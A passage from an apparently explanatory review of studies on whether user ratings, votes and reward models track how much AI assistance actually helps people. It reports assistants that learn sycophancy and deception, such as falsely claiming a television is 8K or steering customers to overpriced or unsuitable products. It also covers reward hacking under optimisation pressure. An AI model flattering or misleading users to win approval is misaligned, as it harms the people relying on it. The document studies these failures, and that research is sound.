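In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. One group worked alone. Everyone else used one of seven language models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat. The researchers timed each task and ran hidden tests on the submitted code. They also recorded how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, and afterwards asked them to rate the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table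 covers the three model types that were tested with both code suggestions and chat.

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, compared with working alone (400 seconds) | +10 s | −64 s | −78 s |
| Suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat answers copied | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, but that conclusion rests largely on one model, CodeLlama-34b. It saved people more than a minute per task compared with the smaller CodeLlama, yet they accepted fewer of its suggestions (5% against 9%) and rated it lower. The difference in acceptance has a p-value of 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance, and three models are too few to estimate a correlation. The third model, GPT-3.5, came first on every measure. No model significantly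 changed the number of tasks people completed.

Some of the complaints about CodeLlama-34b were fair. People said its suggestions ignored the code they had already written and were sometimes in the wrong programming language, and its chat answers took about 10 seconds instead of 5. But people who chatted with it still finished tasks 23% faster than those who chatted with the smaller model, and the task times include that delay.

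The same study found a stronger mismatch between ratings and performance when it compared chat with autocomplete. People rated chat as clearly more helpful, although they performed about equally well with either.

The other early study tested *keyword mnemonics*, which tie a new word to a familiar one. To remember "benevolent", for example, a student might think of a boss who gives employees benefits. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), some of the researchers who later built Planorama gave 45 students a flashcard app for learning difficult English words. A language model had written two mnemonics for each word. A student who got a card wrong saw one of them, rated it from 1 to 5, and met the card again later. After a correct answer, the app could show both mnemonics and ask which would help the student learn best. The researchers counted a mnemonic as more helpful than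 the other if students who saw it needed fewer tries.

Students' ratings favored the more helpful mnemonic in 50.7% of 73 pairs, and their choices favored it in 40.7% of 59 pairs. With margins of error of about 11 and 13 points, both figures are consistent with guessing. The study collected 2,684 ratings, choices and learning records for 752 pairs, fewer than four per pair. The measure of learning was therefore also very noisy, as a mnemonic's measured helpfulness often depended on one or two students.

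Ratings and choices still agreed with each other in 67.5% of 80 pairs, so the students' opinions had some common basis, but it doesn't seem to have been how fast they learned. The correlation between a student's rating of a mnemonic and the number of tries the student needed was only −0.06. It would be strongly negative if students could tell what would help them.

### Developers who felt faster

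In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 developers how much time AI had saved them. The developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

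Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

These developers had finished the work and seen their results, and Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from times the developers themselves had recorded. However, nobody did the same task twice, so a developer may know that a bug fix took her two hours with AI but not whether it would have taken 90 minutes without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to prefer it and may have made the work feel faster.

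They were wrong about whether AI would make the tasks shorter, but they were much better at predicting which tasks would take long. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The slowdown itself probably doesn't apply to newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that METR began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

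METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. It believes the true speed-up is larger than measured, because the missing tasks are those where developers expected AI to help most.

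That argument assumes that developers have some idea of which tasks AI speeds up, and there is a little evidence that they do. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks.

Newer models can save time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Someone who says AI makes her faster is therefore more likely to be right now than in early 2025.

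Users may still be wrong about how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR did not measure outcomes, so the survey can't show how far off the typical answer was.

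### Small tasks and agreeable assistants

People also overestimate how much time AI saves on short tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people in total, using 24 simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. In one study, some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them with or without a chatbot. The predicted time without AI was 99 seconds, close to the actual 94. The predicted time with AI was 43 seconds, but the tasks took 86. People therefore expected AI to save 56 seconds, when the actual saving was about 8.

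On the easier half of the tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. Writing the prompt took more time than waiting for the answer and reading it, even though people copied 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions. Predictions about mental effort were less wrong, with people expecting AI to reduce it by 0.90 points on a 7-point scale when the actual reduction was 0.62.

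Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, this study can't show whether anyone misjudged their own time savings. But trying AI didn't seem to correct the belief. In another of the studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster to do alone.

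Ratings can also reflect an assistant's manner. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave different instructions to several versions of a GPT-5.4-mini assistant. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two *sycophantic* versions were told to flatter and agree with users to different degrees, and a baseline version had no special instructions. They first tested how well each version held on to correct answers when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one. The objective version ended up right 82% of the time, the baseline 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%.

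Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline, and the objective version also scored lower on respect and trust. Another 198 people used the assistants to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails was nearly the same for all versions, with adjusted differences of less than 0.05 on a 5-point scale.

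Naveed and Fain's study shows that users' satisfaction can differ by more than half a point between assistants that help them write equally good emails, although different people did the two tasks. It does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because accuracy and approval were measured in different tasks and the policy questions had no correct answer. The objective version may also have sounded colder. People rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the baseline, so approval did not simply rise with flattery.

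### A game in which players knew how they had done

The clearest evidence in favour of people's ratings comes from Othello, a game in which two players compete to cover an 8 × 8 board with discs of their own colour. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had 111 people play the end of a game with help from an AI coach and then two more endgames without it. Another 100 people played all three alone. After the games without help, everyone rated how successful they had been. The correlation between these ratings and the players' final disc counts was 0.41, and it was nearly the same in both groups.

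To compare this with the agreement rates for plans, one can convert a correlation r into the chance that, of two randomly chosen players, the one with the higher rating also has the higher score. If ratings and scores roughly follow bell curves, then

chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This formula gives 63% for players' ratings of their own success (r = 0.41), 52% for the students' ratings of mnemonics and about 70% for the METR developers' forecasts of task times. The players' ratings were therefore informative but far from precise, and better than the votes in Planorama (54%).

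The ratings were much less accurate about the AI's effect on the players. After the games without help, people who had earlier used the coach rated their success higher than the other group did (2.95 compared with 2.51 on a 7-point scale), but they finished with only 0.25 more discs on average, which is well within the margin of error. The rating gap was 0.32 standard deviations, compared with about 0.03 if ratings had only followed the number of discs at a correlation of 0.41. Perhaps people carried over some confidence from the first game, where the coach had helped them win more discs.

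Players' opinions of the coach also didn't always match how well they played afterwards. One player said the coach was not helpful because it kept telling him to think about his opponent's options instead of naming the best move, but he tied for the highest score in the games without help. Two others strongly agreed that the coach had done what they wanted, but both scored below the median in those games. Li, Bianchi and colleagues chose these players as extreme cases, so their results don't show how common such mismatches are.

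### Judging a result and judging a difference

In these studies, people were fairly good at judging a single result, such as how long a task takes or how well a game went, but much worse at judging the difference that help had made. Three experiments each showed both patterns. The METR developers could forecast task times but not the effect of AI. People doing simple tasks could predict how long they would take but not how much time they would save with help. Othello players knew roughly how well they had done but not how little the earlier coaching had changed their results.

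Part of the reason is that differences between forms of help are often small compared with differences between tasks. Suppose a developer's forecasts are unbiased but typically off by 20 minutes. She will almost always correctly predict that a four-hour task will take longer than a one-hour task. But if AI would shorten the one-hour task to 50 minutes, she will predict a saving only about 64% of the time. So correlations like 0.64, though they can look encouraging, don't show that people can choose the better of two similar options. This doesn't explain why nearly all the developers erred in the same direction, which looks more like the effect of a shared belief about AI.

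A vote between two plans for the same task is a judgment of this harder kind. The user has to estimate a difference, usually a modest one, before seeing either result.

Seeing the result probably helps people judge how useful an AI was, but it isn't enough. The METR developers had finished their tasks and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, because they never saw how the same task would have gone without it. In RealHumanEval, programmers rated helpfulness after working with the model for up to 35 minutes, but whether they kept a suggestion after accepting it was a better signal. They kept accepted code from CodeLlama-34b more often than code from the smaller model, in line with the time it saved them. These programmers could run the code and see whether it worked.

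Users also have to be able to see whether they succeeded. They can roughly tell who won from a finished Othello board, but a student reading a mnemonic can't tell whether she will remember the word. There is no good evidence yet on whether people judge helpfulness better by comparing two options or by rating one at a time. The mnemonics study used both methods, and the 10-point difference between them was well within the margin of error.

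This pattern comes from a handful of studies that differ in their tasks, measures and participants, so something else could explain it. One way to test the explanation, based on METR's fixed research task, would be to have people do two similar tasks, one with each model, and then say which model had helped them more. If half of them saw their own results for both tasks before answering, the researchers would learn whether the lack of that comparison had misled people.

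## What a reward model learned from preferences does to plans

When a reward model chooses an agent's plans or trains the agent, the benefit to users depends on how closely its scores match how helpful the plans are. Planorama tests this directly.

### Six reward models on the Planorama plans

Balepur and colleagues picked six reward models that did well on RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Each model read a request for a plan that would help answer the question accurately and quickly, then scored each plan. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the plan most users had voted for, the plan that had helped users more, and the plan that had worked better for the GPT-4o agent, compared with 50% for guessing.

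| Reward model | Votes, maths | Votes, trivia | Helped users, maths | Helped users, trivia | Helped agent, maths | Helped agent, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 60.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 36.7% |
| GRM | 53.3% | 64.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 38.7% | 40.7% |
| Skywork-Reward | 66.7% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron | 54.0% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 50.7% | 40.0% | 34.7% |
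| InternLM2 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 57.3% | 52.7% | 41.3% | 38.0% |
| ArmoRM | 56.7% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Average | 58.0% | 62.8% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 40.9% | 38.8% |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that reward models predict what people prefer better than what helps them. This is clearly true in trivia, where all six models matched people's votes more often than what helped them, by at least 7 points. In maths, the average difference is only 2 points, and two of the six models matched what helped more often than the votes.

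The six models are general-purpose and weren't trained specifically on plans, so the results show how well such models carry over to plans. A specialised model like the one for recovery plans might predict votes better, but that wouldn't help much here. A model that predicted every majority vote would pick the plan that helped users in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, because that is how often the votes did, and the six models already do about as well.

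The agent's results are more worrying because all twelve figures are below chance, nine of them by more than the 8-point margin of error. The six models agreed with each other in 73% to 91% of pairs, so their results are not six independent findings. But even if they counted as one model, an average of 40% over 300 pairs would be hard to attribute to luck.

Length probably explains part of the below-chance agreement in trivia. Balepur and colleagues combined the judgments of the reward models and GPT-4o, and found that trivia plans with more steps did better in these judgments, though each extra step made a plan less helpful to the agent. The five surface features, such as length and overlap with the question, explained 58% of the variation in the model judgments in trivia and 37% in maths, compared with 14% and 12% for users' votes. But in maths, where agreement was also below chance, the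 number of steps made no clear difference to the judgments or to how much a plan helped the agent.

The choice of questions may also have contributed, because GPT-4o, which also ran the agent, had answered all of them incorrectly without a plan. If reward models give high scores to plans that follow the usual route to an answer, and GPT-4o had already failed by that route, agreement would fall below 50% on these questions even if it were higher in general. Repeating the test with a different agent would help settle this.

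### From an agreement rate to a gain or a loss

How much an agent gains by carrying out the top-scored of several plans depends on the correlation ρ between score and helpfulness among the plans it writes for a task. If both roughly follow bell curves and vary together in the simplest way (a joint normal distribution), then

agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

average gain from the top-scored of n plans = ρ × E[max of n]

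The first formula is the same one used to convert the correlations for Othello players and developers into chances of getting the order right. In the second, E[max of n] is the average height of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the mean. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. A plan that scores one standard deviation above the mean is, on average, ρ standard deviations more helpful than the mean, so the gain is ρ times E[max of n].

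| Agreement rate | ρ | Gain, best of 2 | Gain, best of 16 | Gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.31 | −0.17 | −0.55 | −0.77 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 54% | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

The reward models agreed on average 54% of the time with what helped users and 40% with what helped the agent, so the first and third rows apply. Suppose an agent's budget plans succeed 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between plans. Writing 16 plans and keeping the top-scored one would raise success to 72.2% if agreement is 54%. A perfect score would raise it to 87.7%, so most of the effort of writing and scoring 15 extra plans is wasted. If agreement is 40%, success falls to 64.5%, and the developer would do better to use the agent's first plan.

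A developer who went from 16 plans to 100 to improve quality would lower success further, to 62.3%. If she knew that agreement was 40%, she could carry out the lowest-scored plan instead and gain as much as she would have lost. But she can learn the agreement rate only by running plans and measuring the results.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Noise in Planorama's labels makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If the labels are right 79% of the time, as assumed earlier, an observed 54% corresponds to a true rate of about 57%, and the gain from 16 plans rises from 0.22 to about 0.39 standard deviations. Noise in the agent's labels would likewise mean that the true loss is larger than 0.55.

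The formula also assumes the correlation is the same for extreme scores as for ordinary ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The formula doesn't allow for these declines, because under it a score that helps with a few answers can't start to do harm with more.

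Yu, Wu and Block's explanation is that a large pool contains odd answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and some of these get high scores for the wrong reasons. They therefore lowered each answer's score according to how unfamiliar it was, which kept accuracy at 81.1% on the school problems with 512 answers. On the harder set, choosing by familiarity alone gave 22.1% accuracy, but adding the reward model's score reduced it to 11.0%. The study used answers rather than plans, but a developer who tests a reward model on pairs of ordinary plans could similarly miss its errors on odd ones.

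Training an agent on the scores can change the plans themselves. Picking the best of n returns only plans that the agent already writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a limit on how far this selection can move an agent's output from its starting point:

divergence ≤ log(n) − (n − 1)/n

For 16 plans the limit is about 1.84. Training has no such built-in limit, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original system. It can also produce plans that the agent would never have written before. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines the correlation between a score and the true reward on the original system's behaviour. A correlation measured that way may not hold after training. If an agent learns to repeat the user's words in every step because this raises the score, the old figure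 of 54% no longer applies to its plans.

More votes don't remove this problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much an agent can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is how far the agent may move from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given request. With K at 1.84 and plenty of comparisons, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly above the 1.77 expected from using a perfect score to pick the best of 16 plans. The gain grows slowly with more data. If it is proportional to the square root of log M, going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 35%.

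The formula fitted the experiments well, but those experiments used a large reward model's score as the "true" reward, and the same model made the comparisons. That model belongs to the same Nemotron family as the one in Planorama. The formula therefore describes how quickly comparisons help an agent satisfy whoever makes them, whether or not that person or model judges plans well.

### Tests of judges for agents

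Reward models and judges might do better if they were given an agent's actions as well as its plan. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, tests this with 1,171 pairs of finished runs. The tasks involve complex planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and handling cases where the available tools don't help.

Three language models scored each run from 1 to 5 against a written list of criteria, and the median became the run's score. If the scores differed by 2 points or more, or the models disagreed about a serious fault, the run got another review, and the researchers dropped it if it remained unclear. They then paired a high-scoring run with a lower-scoring one and kept the pair only if a separate judge who compared the two directly agreed on which was better.

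Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals, which shows that people can apply the criteria consistently. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the labels are reliable, but these κ values don't measure how often the two people agreed with the language models' labels.

The best judge, Qwen-Plus, picked the preferred run 70.0% of the time on average. The best reward model, Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, reached 69.2%, and GPT-5 68.5%. GPT-5 did best of all on refusals, at 84.8%, but got only 45.8% on the hardest multi-turn planning tasks, which is consistent with guessing given that there were only 73 such pairs. Several judges and reward models fell below 50% when the runs were longer than 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

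Some of the judges' mistakes resemble those users make when surface cues sway them. Judges often favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered the question directly. When a user changed her request partway through, weaker judges still gave credit for completing the original request. The test covers models up to 2025, so newer models may do better.

The labels don't record whether a run helped anyone. The planning criteria give the lowest score to a run that claims to have used a tool it never called, or that reports facts its tools didn't return. Checking for these serious faults is more informative than asking which plan looks better. But an agent that followed Plan A would pass these checks, because its tools did return £2,900.

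In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used rules instead of opinions to make labels for ToolRM, a set of small reward models that score agents' tool calls. (Agarwal and colleagues gave the same name to a different reward model that year.) The rules compare the calls in an agent's response with those in a reference answer. If the reference fetches a statement with account = card and month = May, an agent that fetches the card statement for June has one of the two settings right and scores 0.5. A response with a different number of calls from the reference scores 0.

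The researchers trained ToolRM on about 30,000 pairs of responses to pick the higher-scoring one in each pair. They then tested it on TRBench-BFCL, a set of 2,983 pairs that each contain a correct response and another model's mistake.

| Judge or reward model | Chance level | All pairs | Tasks with several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| ToolRM (4B-Thinking version) | 25% | 71.9% | 52.1% |
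| InternLM2 reward model | 50% | 71.2% | 61.2% |

The chance levels differ because a judge that reads both responses has to pick the right one in both presentation orders, while a reward model scores each response separately and only has to score the right one higher. ToolRM's 71.9%, up from 57.6% before training, is therefore more impressive than the reward model's 71.2%.

The last column comes closest to measuring outcomes, because its task labels depend on the final state of the system and the agent's responses. All three did worst there. In a separate test on 823 problems, using ToolRM to choose among several answers raised a small model's accuracy by 3.2 points over taking a single answer.

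Matching a reference answer is still different from helping a user. If the reference fetches two statements and the agent also fetches the account balance to check the total, the agent scores 0 for making an extra call. A check like this is the kind of step that made Plan B better.

InternLM2 reward models scored 67.0% on Plan-RewardBench and 71.2% on TRBench-BFCL, but they picked the plan that helped users in only 57.3% of Planorama's maths pairs and 52.7% of its trivia pairs. The tasks differ a lot, and the model versions may too. Still, a good score on a benchmark for agents doesn't guarantee that a reward model can tell which plan will help.

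### Testing a system on the votes that trained it

Balepur and colleagues point out that developers often fail to notice when what users prefer differs from what helps them, because they use preferences both to train models and to evaluate them. In Planorama, evaluating plans by users' votes could hide a loss of helpfulness. On average, the six reward models agreed with users' votes in 60% of pairs and with the agent's results in 40%. According to the selection formulas, using a reward model to choose the best of 16 plans would raise the plans' standing with voters by 0.55 standard deviations and lower their helpfulness to the agent by the same amount.

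If the developer then tests the selected plans against plans picked at random, the same assumptions imply that voters would prefer the selected plan about 65% of the time, which looks like a clear improvement. But the agent would do better with the selected plan only about 35% of the time, and recruiting new voters wouldn't reveal this.

Using a different reward model as a check isn't much better, since the six agreed with each other so often. Choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score isn't much better either, because the score mostly measures agreement with existing judgments about which response is better. Public rankings can have a similar problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) notes that Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, ranks models by fitting those votes with the same formula that RLHF uses in training.

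To catch the problem, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. Checking a few hundred plans this way would be enough to show whether agreement is closer to 40% or 60%.

### Accurate votes can still favour the wrong plan

Gölz and colleagues show that pooling votes can go wrong even when people are good at judging which plan will help, because a vote records which plan someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

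Suppose 100 people choose between Plan A and Plan B, and the agent has to use the same plan for all of them. For 18 people, the card bill appears on both statements, and Plan B saves each of them an hour of sorting out a wrong total. The other 82 don't have this problem, and Plan A saves each of them 6 minutes. Plan B would save 18 hours in total, and Plan A would save 8.2 hours.

Each person votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the difference in benefit in place of the difference in scores. β sets how reliably people pick the option that is better for them. If an hour counts as a benefit of 1 and β is 5, each of the 18 votes for Plan B with a probability of 99%, and each of the 82 votes for Plan A with a probability of 62%. On average, Plan A wins by 51 votes to 49, although it saves less than half as much time in total and everyone is more likely than not to vote for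 the plan that helps them. Each of the 18 has ten times as much at stake as each of the 82, but their votes can't fully reflect this because they are already almost certain to vote for Plan B.

Gölz and colleagues call the loss *distortion*. It is the average benefit of the best possible policy divided by the average benefit of the policy that a method learns from votes, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and in the example the ratio is about 2.2. They prove that when each person votes once and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

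(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β))

The bound is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5, and 5.00 when β is 10, so the guarantee gets worse as people vote more reliably. When votes are noisy, someone with more at stake is noticeably more likely to vote for her preferred plan, so the totals carry some information about how much people care. That information disappears when everyone always votes for the plan they prefer.

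Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote, on average. It would still choose Plan A in the example, because Plan A wins the vote, but its worst-case distortion is as small as possible. For large β, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can be about twice the limit even with no restriction on how far the agent may move from its starting version. With the usual restriction, their distortion can grow exponentially with β. Part of the reason is that they give each response a single score, and when people disagree, this score depends on which alternatives the response was compared with.

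These are worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller in practice. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They simulated one vote per person from the ratings, trained on most of the votes, and used the remaining people's ratings to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups, such as people with children. With Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, meaning the best single policy for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. Serving the coffees at random reduced the distortion to 1.12, and a method that took people's groups into account did best, at 1.08.

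A budgeting agent could do something similar by asking whether the user pays her card bill from the same bank account, and using Plan B if she does. This works when people's votes, or their answers to such questions, reflect what helps them. Planorama found little evidence that they do. But the approach could matter more for the malicious software update, where a few users may lose a week's work and everyone else an hour's if a backup is restored.

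## Ways of getting feedback that tracks help

People who vote on plans misjudge them mostly because they can't foresee the results. A developer can show voters the consequences, measure results without asking anyone, train the voters, ask users about their goals, or record users' behavior. These remedies differ a lot in cost, and some fix problems other than this lack of foresight.

### Showing people the consequences first

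In Liang and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), the judge gives feedback only after a simulator has shown her the outcome, so the assistant gains nothing by making her too optimistic.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and a cheap set has a 30% chance of being 8K. A suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, she expects −0.4 from buying, so she doesn't buy the set and gets 0. If the assistant tells her the set is 8K and raises her confidence to 95%, she expects 0.9 and is delighted with the service, although the purchase is still worth −0.4 on average. Collecting her rating after she learns whether the set is 8K, rather than immediately, would therefore reward the honest answer instead of the false claim.

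Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much hindsight a judge needs. Suppose the benefit at each step lies within a range of width R, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the judge sees N steps ahead, the part she hasn't seen can change her comparison of two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 if the user judges immediately, 1.1 if she judges after 20 steps, and 0.05 after 50. A user who judges her household budget on the day she gets it has seen very little of its effects if a wrong total matters only when she plans next year's spending.

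To test the method, Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants on 10,000 comparisons. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated a customer who needed a product with a particular feature and could learn about the three available products only by asking. The customer visited two shops and chose the shop with the better service. In the hindsight version, the customer learned before choosing whether its purchase had the required feature. Liang and colleagues also scored each customer's utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

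When the assistants trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose and utility fell. By the end of RLHF, the average satisfaction of Llama-2-7B's customers was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and their average utility was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something without the feature they needed, which was worse for them than buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 with a cruder simulator built on the assistant's own small model. The pattern was the same with DPO, where utility was −0.51 after immediate feedback and 0.18 after hindsight feedback.

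Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with Llama-3-8B assistants, half with each kind. People rated the service once they had decided what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
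| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared these assistants on immediate ratings would have seen no difference between them, although the one trained on immediate feedback left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the assistant trained on hindsight feedback (p = 0.0005) but not for the one trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). If each test covered 100 people, the correlations were about 0.34 and 0.07. This would be expected if training on immediate ratings teaches an assistant to please customers whether or not the product suits them. But the study with people didn't include an untrained assistant, so it can't show how much of the gap arose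 because immediate feedback made one assistant worse and how much because hindsight feedback made the other better.

Hindsight feedback can only catch problems that the judge gets to see. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a shop had two dishwashers with adjustable racks, for $950 and $770, and the hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the expensive one. The customer bought it. Learning that the racks were adjustable would have satisfied her, because nothing told her that she had overpaid by $180. Hindsight feedback on Plan A would miss the mistake in the same way if the simulator showed the user a tidy spreadsheet with a total of £2,900. She would need to see a check against her account balances. That check is much harder to produce than looking up whether a television has 8K resolution, and a simulator that could produce it would already have found the mistake.

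The models are also small and several years old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current assistants, though any assistant trained on immediate ratings has the same incentive. The training feedback came from a simulated customer. Its choices matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, but with so few scenarios the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

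Simulated hindsight takes little computing or money. Generating the training data took a little over two days of computing, and the 200 participants earned $1.10 each. Liang and colleagues didn't test it on plans, but developers often wouldn't need a simulator for those. For example, an agent can carry out both budget plans on copies of the user's files and show her both results. This doubles the computing, but if she saw totals of £2,900 and £2,000 side by side, she would know that at least one was wrong, which she couldn't tell from either alone. Simulation is still necessary for actions that an agent can't try out first, such as booking a flight.

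### Asking again after a few days

Instead of simulating consequences, researchers can wait for them to happen. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. The first prompt appears when the conversation falls into one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. The second appears when the user later gets an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel confirmation after a chat about where to stay. This prompt shows the conversation again and lets the user say whether they would now rate it differently.

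Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. When ratings changed, they usually fell. Trust fell in 32 of the 40 cases where it changed, accuracy in 20 of 23, and clarity in all 29.

Trust was the only one of the five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about 21% of the time. The evidence is also weaker than 71 pairs of ratings would suggest. The p-value for the clarity ratings is 0.068, which is too high to come from 29 independent changes in the same direction, so the tests apparently compared each person's average ratings. Averaging is a sensible way to handle repeated ratings from the same people, but it leaves at most eight data points.

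The interviews better illustrate what a second rating can add. One participant confidently repeated a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, until one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. She couldn't have known this when she gave her first rating. Another raised his ratings for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers on the subject. However, Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't measure outcomes. They acknowledge that lower ratings could reflect better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one should have foreseen a problem.

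BITE uses a crude rule to decide when to ask for feedback. It divides the number of distinct words that the email and the conversation share by the total number of distinct words across the two, and asks when the result is above 0.5. An email with 100 distinct words can therefore never match a conversation with 200 or more, however closely they are related. An agent that has carried out a plan could choose a better moment based on what it changed. For example, if it edited a budget, it could ask about the edit when the user next opens the file.

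The participants earned $40 to $100 each, or about $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings. They also had to let an extension read their chats and emails. BITE kept their browsing history on their own computers and asked for permission each time before sharing any of it, but three of the eight still wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

A second rating also leaves users without a comparison, the same lack that misled the developers in METR's trial. Someone who follows one plan and rates it two days later still doesn't know how the other plan would have turned out.

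### Measuring results for a sample of plans

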